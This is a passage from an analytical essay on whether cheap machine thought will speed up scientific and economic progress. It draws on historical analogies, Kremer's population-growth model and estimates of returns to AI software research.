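Better access may also have narrowed what people read. James Evans reported in 2008 that as journals put more back issues online, authors cited newer papers and concentrated on fewer of them. Other researchers disputed this, finding that citations had been spreading over more papers. Evans and his colleagues have since found a similar pattern with AI. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, they found that the range of topics shrank by about 4.6% as scientists adopted AI.

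### Why the benefits took so long

| Invention | What became cheap | Fall in cost | Early effect | Slower effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, about 3200 BC | Storing information | No meaningful figure | Accounts | Long astronomical records, after more than 2,000 years |
| Printing, about 1450 | Copying text | Two-thirds off book prices in 50 years | Manuals for merchants, growth of ports | Scientific journals, after about 215 years |
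| Journals, 1665 | Sharing a single result | No good figure | Quicker exchange between scholars | Faster growth of the literature, after about 150 years |
| Electronic computers, about 1945 | Calculation | About 90-fold a decade | Computed weather forecasts, after about 5 years | Faster US productivity growth, after about 50 years |
| Computer networks, 1980s | Contact between researchers | No good figure | More joint papers between universities | No clear change in the growth of the literature |

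The slower effects had several causes, so the delays in the table don't measure how long each invention took to have an effect on its own. Two explanations of such delays are especially relevant to machine thought.

In 1990, when people were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation by comparing computers with electric motors. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and didn't reach half until around 1920.

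A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to every machine. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved relatively little. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But these gains required a new kind of factory, and few companies wanted to tear down an old one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity finally rose quickly in the 1920s.

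The other explanation comes from Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Nicolas Appert, for example, worked out by about 1810 that food would keep for months if he sealed it in bottles and heated them. He didn't know that heat killed microbes, which Louis Pasteur showed half a century later. Without that explanation, people had to rely mostly on trial and error to preserve a new food. Mokyr argues that many earlier bursts of invention faded because people didn't understand their techniques well enough to keep improving them.

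In Mokyr's view, theorists and practical people started to learn from each other in the eighteenth century. Scientific societies, public lectures and illustrated encyclopedias of trades made it easier to find out what others knew. Printing was necessary for much of this, but people also had to build the institutions and want to share their knowledge. This would explain why the sustained growth of the Industrial Revolution came only after three centuries of cheap books.

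cpwalker applies the argument to AI, and concludes that a tenfold acceleration of science would require open data, rewards for reporting failures, and better links between researchers and practitioners. Part of the case relies on AI remaining far from full automation of science. As evidence, the essay cites a DeepMind test from early 2026 in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to mathematical problems were meaningfully correct. OpenAI's results in October make that evidence look dated. But the point about sharing failures doesn't depend on how capable the models are. If a laboratory never publishes the 40 compounds that didn't work, a better model still can't read about them.

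### Tools that carry thought and machines that produce it

A serious objection to all of these comparisons is that none of the earlier inventions could produce an idea. A book contains what its author thought, and a network delivers it to somebody else. A person still had to do the thinking, however cheap these inventions became.

The objection also allows the opposite reading of the history. Cheap books and cheap calculation may have had modest effects because a shortage of human thought limited the growth of knowledge. If so, cheap machine thought would relieve that shortage, and a small effect from printing would be no reason to expect a small effect from AI.

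That reading fits some cases better than others. Unlike a trillion clerks, an expert-level machine could decide which calculations were worth doing. But Brahe and Kepler lacked accurate measurements as well as good ideas, and they couldn't have worked out where Mars was from theories alone. Weather forecasters also lacked accurate measurements of starting conditions. Machine thought could have helped astronomers and forecasters design better instruments, but someone would still have had to build them and, in astronomy, wait for the planets to move.

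Computing is the closest comparison, because calculation is a kind of thought that people used to be paid to do. Its history suggests that we can infer very little about the size of a benefit from a huge fall in price, and I think the same applies to machine thought. Machine thought may become a million times cheaper, but its value will depend on how many tasks people can use it for and whether they run out of the most valuable ones. General reasoning should do much better than arithmetic on both counts, because it has many more uses. But the benefit will still be much smaller than the fall in price might suggest if most of the extra thought goes into questions that hardly matter or whose answers nobody can test.

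The benefits of AI will probably also arrive in the same order, first where people can quickly use or check the results, and later where they have to build equipment or institutions. Merchants could use an arithmetic manual as soon as they bought it, and a forecaster could check a calculation the next day. Building an observatory or an institution like the Royal Society took much longer. Similarly, mathematicians with proof checkers have gained more from AI so far than laboratories have.

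The length of past delays is a weaker guide to future ones. People spent many of the years between the first electric motor and the well-designed factory working out how to use the motor. Expert-level machines could do much of that thinking. A company would still have to put up the new building, and might still wait for the old one to wear out. I therefore expect delays to shrink more in software and mathematics than in fields where progress depends on new equipment or on people changing how they work together.

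The growth rates are the part of this history that applies least to cheap machine thought. The scientific literature has grown at about 5% a year since 1952, even as researchers gained computers, databases and the internet, which is a reason to doubt that better tools automatically make growth accelerate. But these tools helped existing researchers, whereas cheap human-level thought would add millions of new ones, so growth in the human population is a closer precedent.

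## Whether more minds have meant faster progress

For most of human history, population and its growth rate rose together. Around 10,000 BC there were perhaps 4 million people, growing by roughly 0.005% a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2% a year. If population grew faster because more people had more ideas, adding machine minds might have a similar effect.

### From ideas to food to people

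As Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, set it out, the argument has four steps:

1. People produce what they live on from technology and a fixed amount of land. Output is A·N^a, where A is the level of technology and N is the number of people. The exponent a is below 1, because each extra person on the same land adds less than the last.
2. Whenever people have more than they need to get by, population grows until income per person is back at y, the level that just keeps population steady. Technology therefore sets the number of people: N = (A/y)^(1/(1−a)).
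3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everybody can use the invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g·N, where g measures how inventive each person is.
4. Since population follows technology, it grows at a rate of g·N/(1−a). The more people there are, the higher the percentage.

Step 3 works because sharing an idea doesn't use it up. A million people can use a better way of storing grain as easily as ten can.

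Writing c for g/(1−a), step 4 becomes dN/dt = c·N², which is the growth formula with p = 2. Its solution is

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − c·N₀·t)

where N₀ is the starting population. N reaches infinity when t = 1/(c·N₀), so this is singular growth. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population figures. They concluded, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The day passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

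### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest fit, each extra billion people raised the population growth rate by about 0.52 percentage points.

| Starting year | People (millions) | Growth a year in the period that followed | Growth a year on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
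| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but the last few periods dominate that result. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the figure fell to 62%.

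Kremer argued against the possibility that knowledge, which was growing along with population, sped itself up regardless of the number of people. To produce the same curve that way, he said, every doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate about eight times higher. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such an increase in its growth rate.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) provides separate support for step 2. It compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology and land led to denser populations, but not noticeably richer ones.

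### Five places cut off by the sea

To test whether more people produce more ideas, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other. Comparing modern countries can't show this, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had far fewer people than Zaire, but it could use inventions from all over the world. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with the same technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

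In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, technology was more advanced in larger regions. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came last, lacking even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which was smaller still, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order of size, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

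Kremer also worked out how densely populated each region should have been, choosing the rate of invention that gave the right answer for the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

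The model's figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one. To match the Old World, the model also has to treat people as about six times as inventive as in the fit to world population. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality may explain part of these mismatches.

The order is still striking, but five places are too few to separate the effect of population from the other effects of a large landmass, such as having more plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmanians also lost skills their ancestors had, including how to make bone tools, so a small society may fall behind both because it invents less and because it forgets more.

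### Three bursts of growth, or one curve?

The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into a few long periods of steady growth, with rapid changes between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted three of these periods, or "modes", to estimates of world output over two million years. In a version from May 2000, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry the doubling time is falling towards 6.3 years.

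The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every week or two. In a later version, Hanson wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

This extrapolates from very few transitions, and it depends on how the modes are combined. When Hanson added four modes together, the fit was almost as good, but the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. The three-mode version also implied that, if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Growth has not moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time either; the world economy took about 19 years to double after 2000.

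Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single curve but added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. Leaving out the shocks, his equation is

growth rate of world output = s·Y^B + δ

where Y is world output, s sets the pace and δ allows for steady losses such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, it is singular. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, which means that doubling the economy raises the first term by about 46%. In half of his simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047.

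In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman shows that it leaves a lot out. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts, and growth since 1960 has been slower. When he fitted the same equation to population alone, the median date of the explosion moved to 2175. When he fitted it to output per person, a typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could collapse as well as grow much faster.

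### How much of the curve is guesswork?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so any figure for that period is an estimate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Hanson's output figures aren't an independent check, because he took them from DeLong (1998), who built them on Kremer's population estimates.

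Even a modest error in a population estimate can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was actually 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%.

Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this was part of a much older trend. A single change of pace fits the evidence at least as well. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) also suggests that growth sped up in a few jumps. Productivity historically rose by roughly constant amounts, and those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

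The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so it should fit the data better even if it's wrong. He added that growth kept accelerating for much of the period after 1500, where the data are best, but accepted that the figures for AD 1 were probably too unreliable to use. Roodman, also commenting on Garfinkel's post, said he was open to growth accelerating in episodes, but that this wouldn't rule out a singularity. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the modes get shorter and growth still reaches infinity in a finite time.

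Garfinkel's criticism weakens the projected dates more than the idea that more people produce more ideas. If much of the curve is guesswork, it can't reliably predict 2047 or any other year. The evidence from isolated regions doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, though it is weak by itself.

### When richer people had fewer children

In 2020 the world had nearly 8 billion people. Kremer's fitted line implies that a population of that size should grow by about 4% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%. Slate Star Codex's "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019) dates the break from this trend to 1960. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

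Kremer had already explained in 1993 why this would happen. People can only have children so fast, and incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can grow. At first, people have more surviving children as they get richer, but at higher incomes they have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Better technology then makes people richer instead of more numerous, and step 2 of the model fails.

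The break therefore doesn't show that people stopped having ideas, since more output used to bring more people and no longer does. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years.

### Machines as the missing children

Machine minds could restore the link between growing wealth and a growing number of minds. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies, whereas people have tended to have fewer children as they got richer. Machine minds would also fit Kremer's model better than people did, because he assumed for simplicity that population adjusts to technology immediately, and a company can add copies much faster than people can raise children.

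Whether the restored link would be strong enough for an explosion depends on how many minds each improvement supports. In the notation of the idea production function, if 1% more knowledge brings η% more researchers, growth is explosive when η × λ/β is above 1. In Kremer's model, η is 1/(1−a). If land accounts for a third of output, which he thought a generous estimate, a is 2/3 and η is 3. With λ/β at 1/3, the value for the modern American economy, the product is exactly 1, so the old link between food and people would have been just strong enough for exponential growth even with ideas as hard to find as they are today.

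An economy of machines could do better, because extra output could pay for more machine workers and equipment. If only land and raw materials stayed fixed, and they made up a tenth of inputs, η would be 10, well above what explosive growth requires. But this calculation leaves out weak links and the years it takes to build chip factories and power stations. The software loop avoids most of that construction, but its η is only 1.

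### More minds used to bring more hands

The comparison with machines also requires each new mind to contribute about as much as a person did. Kremer's A is technology that people actually used, so his g measures how often somebody had an idea that worked. Each extra farmer could do the work of trying a new way of planting, usually had a field to try it in, and could find out by the next harvest whether it was any good. The capacity to test ideas therefore grew along with the capacity to produce them. A data centre adds only the capacity to produce ideas, except where a computer can run the test or robots can do the physical work.

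Machine minds would also use materials and energy, which the simplest models ignore. Roodman ran a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources. Output took off as before, but resources then ran down and output fell to zero. He doesn't treat this as a forecast, since people would respond to the shortage, but it shows how the same feedback could end in a crash.

### Ten million people or ten million copies

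In step 3, Kremer treats each extra person as another chance of an idea. Suppose an idea would occur to one person in a million. Among ten million people who think independently, about ten will have it, and the chance that nobody does is only 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that there are ten million copies of one model, and an even chance that something in its training keeps all of them from having the idea. Then the chance that none of them has it is at least one half, however many copies there are.

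Kremer did allow for people duplicating each other's work. He combined the long-run population data with modern growth rates and estimated that doubling the number of people multiplies new ideas by about 2.3 (a λ of 1.2), which suggests that the benefits of contact and specialisation outweighed the harm from duplication. If the same held for machines, doubling a machine workforce would more than double its new ideas. But larger populations were also more varied. They spread over more climates, grew more crops and did more kinds of work, so we can't tell from the historical data how much of the gain came from having more people and how much came from the differences between them.

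Copies of a stored model won't lose skills the way Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools. Developers can also make copies less alike by training them on different data or giving them different problems. Only experiments on machines can show how much that helps, since no society has ever grown by duplicating its members. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at Erdős's problems are a small early hint that copies share blind spots.

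## Whether AI research on AI feeds on itself

AI research is the field where the work of additional AIs is most likely to cover the cost of running them, so if cheap machine thought causes an intelligence explosion anywhere, it should do so there. If the AIs find a way for a model to run with less computation, the company can run more copies on the same chips and have them look for further savings. Most of the testing also happens on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for a harvest or a clinical trial to find out whether an idea works.

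### When each gain pays for the next

Suppose machines do all the research on AI software. The research labour they supply is

L = C·A

where C is the computing power that runs them and A is the efficiency of the software. Doubling either one doubles the number of copies. The idea production function, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), then becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

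growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

New chip factories take years to build, so assume for now that C stays fixed. The growth rate then rises as the software improves if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative effort doubles the workforce one and a half times, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes longer, and progress slows down.

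Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. His r and λ/β both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but they can otherwise differ widely. With the values for the American economy (λ = 1, β = 3), λ/β is 1/3 and Ord's r is −1.

### How high is r?

The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past gains in the efficiency of AI training with the number of people publishing research in each subfield. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists two of them alongside estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

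| Field | Estimate by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but the range is one estimate based on a short history.

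Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress.

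| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.0 | 3.9× |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.2 | 11× |

After about a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. Efficiency has risen 512-fold by then. Under the formula, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later, so the formula must stop applying soon after progress reaches this speed, if not before.

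The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also suspicious, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 to allow for duplicated work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Computing power was growing at the same time as the number of researchers, so the estimate may include progress that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that it would make r look too high.

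The speed depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio, r. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, β would be 0.72, and reaching ten times today's pace would take about two years instead of a year and a half. That's a modest difference, and a lower r would matter far more.

Other errors could push r in either direction. The estimates measure how much less compute it takes to train a model, but the number of copies depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. r would also be higher if cleverer researchers have a big advantage over more numerous ones, since the formula treats better models as equivalent to extra copies.

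Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8, and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. After three years, efficiency would have risen roughly 50-fold, compared with 256-fold if every doubling had taken 4.5 months. Most people would struggle to tell the two paths apart in the first few months.

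### Experiments still need chips

Research on AI software doesn't require physical experiments, but testing an idea often means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a company had millions of machine researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

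Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

More efficient software wouldn't by itself let researchers run more trials on the same chips. Suppose they trust a new training method only after a trial one-hundredth the size of the training run for the company's best model. If efficiency doubles, the old trial needs half as much computing. But the company also uses the gain to make its best model, in effect, twice as large, so the next trial has to be twice as large too and needs as much computing as the old one did before the gain.

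It is unclear whether trials have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and cheap thought could improve those predictions. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and some methods may help only in large models.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

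Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what this could mean for an explosion on fixed chips:

capability = min(A, T)·T

Here T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. Beyond that point, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capability would not increase until more chips arrived.

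They also give a good reason not to assume that the historical pattern will always hold. Developers had more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would work at large scale. A company that couldn't add chips would look for methods that got more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Some parts of the work will improve first

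AI is also likely to help with some parts of AI research much more than others. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls only by about half, because the other process costs the same as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI has improved less makes up most of the cost. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip.

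A test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that machine researchers can run out of easy gains quickly. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour. The AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply than that, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a single task that people had already worked hard on. Still, it is some evidence against expecting ten thousand dollars' worth of agents to be ten times as useful as a thousand dollars' worth.

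A shortage of data could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by training models on their own successful attempts. The same approach suits AI research because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster, though it can't as easily learn which research question will matter in two years.

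That kind of judgement may be among the last things to automate. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering and still reached results that the original researchers rejected. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation produces an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. But that model includes progress in hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

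### Separate thresholds for efficiency and capability

Software can improve in two ways that a single measure of quality doesn't distinguish. It can let AI do a larger share of research tasks, or let AI do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls the first capability and the second efficiency, and argues that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

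Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks in a company's research project. Even if it becomes a thousand times more efficient at them, people still have to do the other 20%, and their speed soon limits the project. If AI instead learns to do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so it has no more machine labour than before.

Each condition therefore has its own version of r. The efficiency version divides the logarithmic growth of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, just over the threshold of 1.

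The capability version is harder to estimate because there is no list of every task in AI research. The paper relies on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, a longer horizon means it can automate a larger share of the work. The paper estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, it estimates capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

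That figure depends on a questionable estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. The paper bases this estimate on 96 tasks in METR's test, but METR chose those tasks, and they may not resemble a researcher's week. The conclusion holds even if the estimate is wrong by a good deal. With the lowest value the paper considers for this input, and everything else unchanged, capability returns would still be about 1.4.

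The efficiency estimate is much less robust. It combines one study of the falling cost of running models with three studies of training. The running-cost study alone implies returns of about 1.4, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure for gains that don't depend on scale implies about 0.1. An explosion is plausible if returns are 1.4 but extremely unlikely if they are 0.1.

When all the inputs are drawn at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. The paper warns against quoting this as an even chance of an explosion, since the share depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Its more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases, so it may be a mistake to watch only for new abilities.

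### How long each round takes

The formulas above treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that the time one round takes, here called loop time, determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose every round takes a year. However large the improvements are, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can therefore grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any date. To reach infinity, infinitely many rounds would have to fit into a limited time, so loop time has to fall towards zero. It also has to fall fast enough:

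| Length of successive rounds | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 100 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | No limit |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | No limit |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

In the second row, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. Only the third row allows singular growth, meaning infinite growth in a finite time. Solomonoff's story of ever faster computers ends in infinity because each round takes half as long as the one before, so the total time stays finite.

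The size of each improvement matters little. Capability would reach infinity in the third row even if each round added only the same fixed amount, but it wouldn't in the second row even if each round squared it.

Rising growth rates don't imply that a quantity will become infinite by some finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, yet the measure would be finite on every future date. The same is true of continuous growth under a formula such as dA/dt = A·log(A), which could describe a research community in which each member becomes a little more productive as the community grows.

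Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would soon exhaust the gains unless the underlying model changed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades.

He suggests that an explosion might therefore go through several phases:

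1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. Machines take over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
3. Rounds approach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

Suppose each round doubles capability, and the time per round falls from 12 months to 6 and then to a minimum of 3. Capability goes from doubling once a year to growing 16-fold a year. This is still exponential growth, only faster, but the speed would be a problem for a regulator who needs a year to write a rule. Ord stresses that even a steady tenfold speedup could be dangerous without any singularity.

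Loop time also matters for Chan and colleagues' forecast, in which the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, progress could never get much faster than it is now. For the forecast to hold, companies would have to get several doublings from each run, shorten the runs or find most of their gains between runs. All three are possible, since developers already improve models after the main run, but nobody knows how much any of them could speed up progress.

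Ord also concludes that an r measured over the past few years can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because that depends on the whole future path. This limits the use of r as an early warning. A measured value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than it appears from the formula.

### Has the feedback started?

Cunningham and colleagues try to test whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity.

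They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. They assume returns to research effort of 1, meaning that doubling the effort doubles efficiency, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

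The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would require a more than ninefold gain.

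Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't make the whole research process four times as fast. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparison is inexact.

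But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. In a more recent study, Ho estimates that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power going to coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The answer is probably "not yet", but one better measurement could change it.

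The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The companies' own figures show how much of the work AI now does:

- At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
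- Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview beat its human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

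Lines of code measure how much code is generated, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many improvements. The 26% figure is more informative because Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time staff spend on it. But it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated any particular task.

Anthropic does not report a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before.

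Some evidence also supports a more sceptical view. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that better test scores don't always make people more productive in real work. Past software progress, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as smooth and steady, also shows no sign of a strong feedback loop, but most of it happened before AI agents could do much research.

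One reply is that hardly anyone who takes the explosion seriously claims that it has already begun. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold. Another is that a process with many weak links looks unimpressive until machines have taken over nearly all of them, so both a sceptic and a believer might expect modest results in 2026. That reply is sound, but it makes the believer's view hard to test until late in the process. The weaknesses of current systems are good evidence about the present but much weaker evidence about 2028.

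Money could also close part of the gap by paying for more chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add together, and the total has to exceed 1. At 9% per point, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the loops that run through money would have to supply the remaining 0.4. Nobody has measured them well. They are also easier to obstruct than the software loop, since data centres need power, land and local acceptance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

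### Would the gains reach fields with slow tests?

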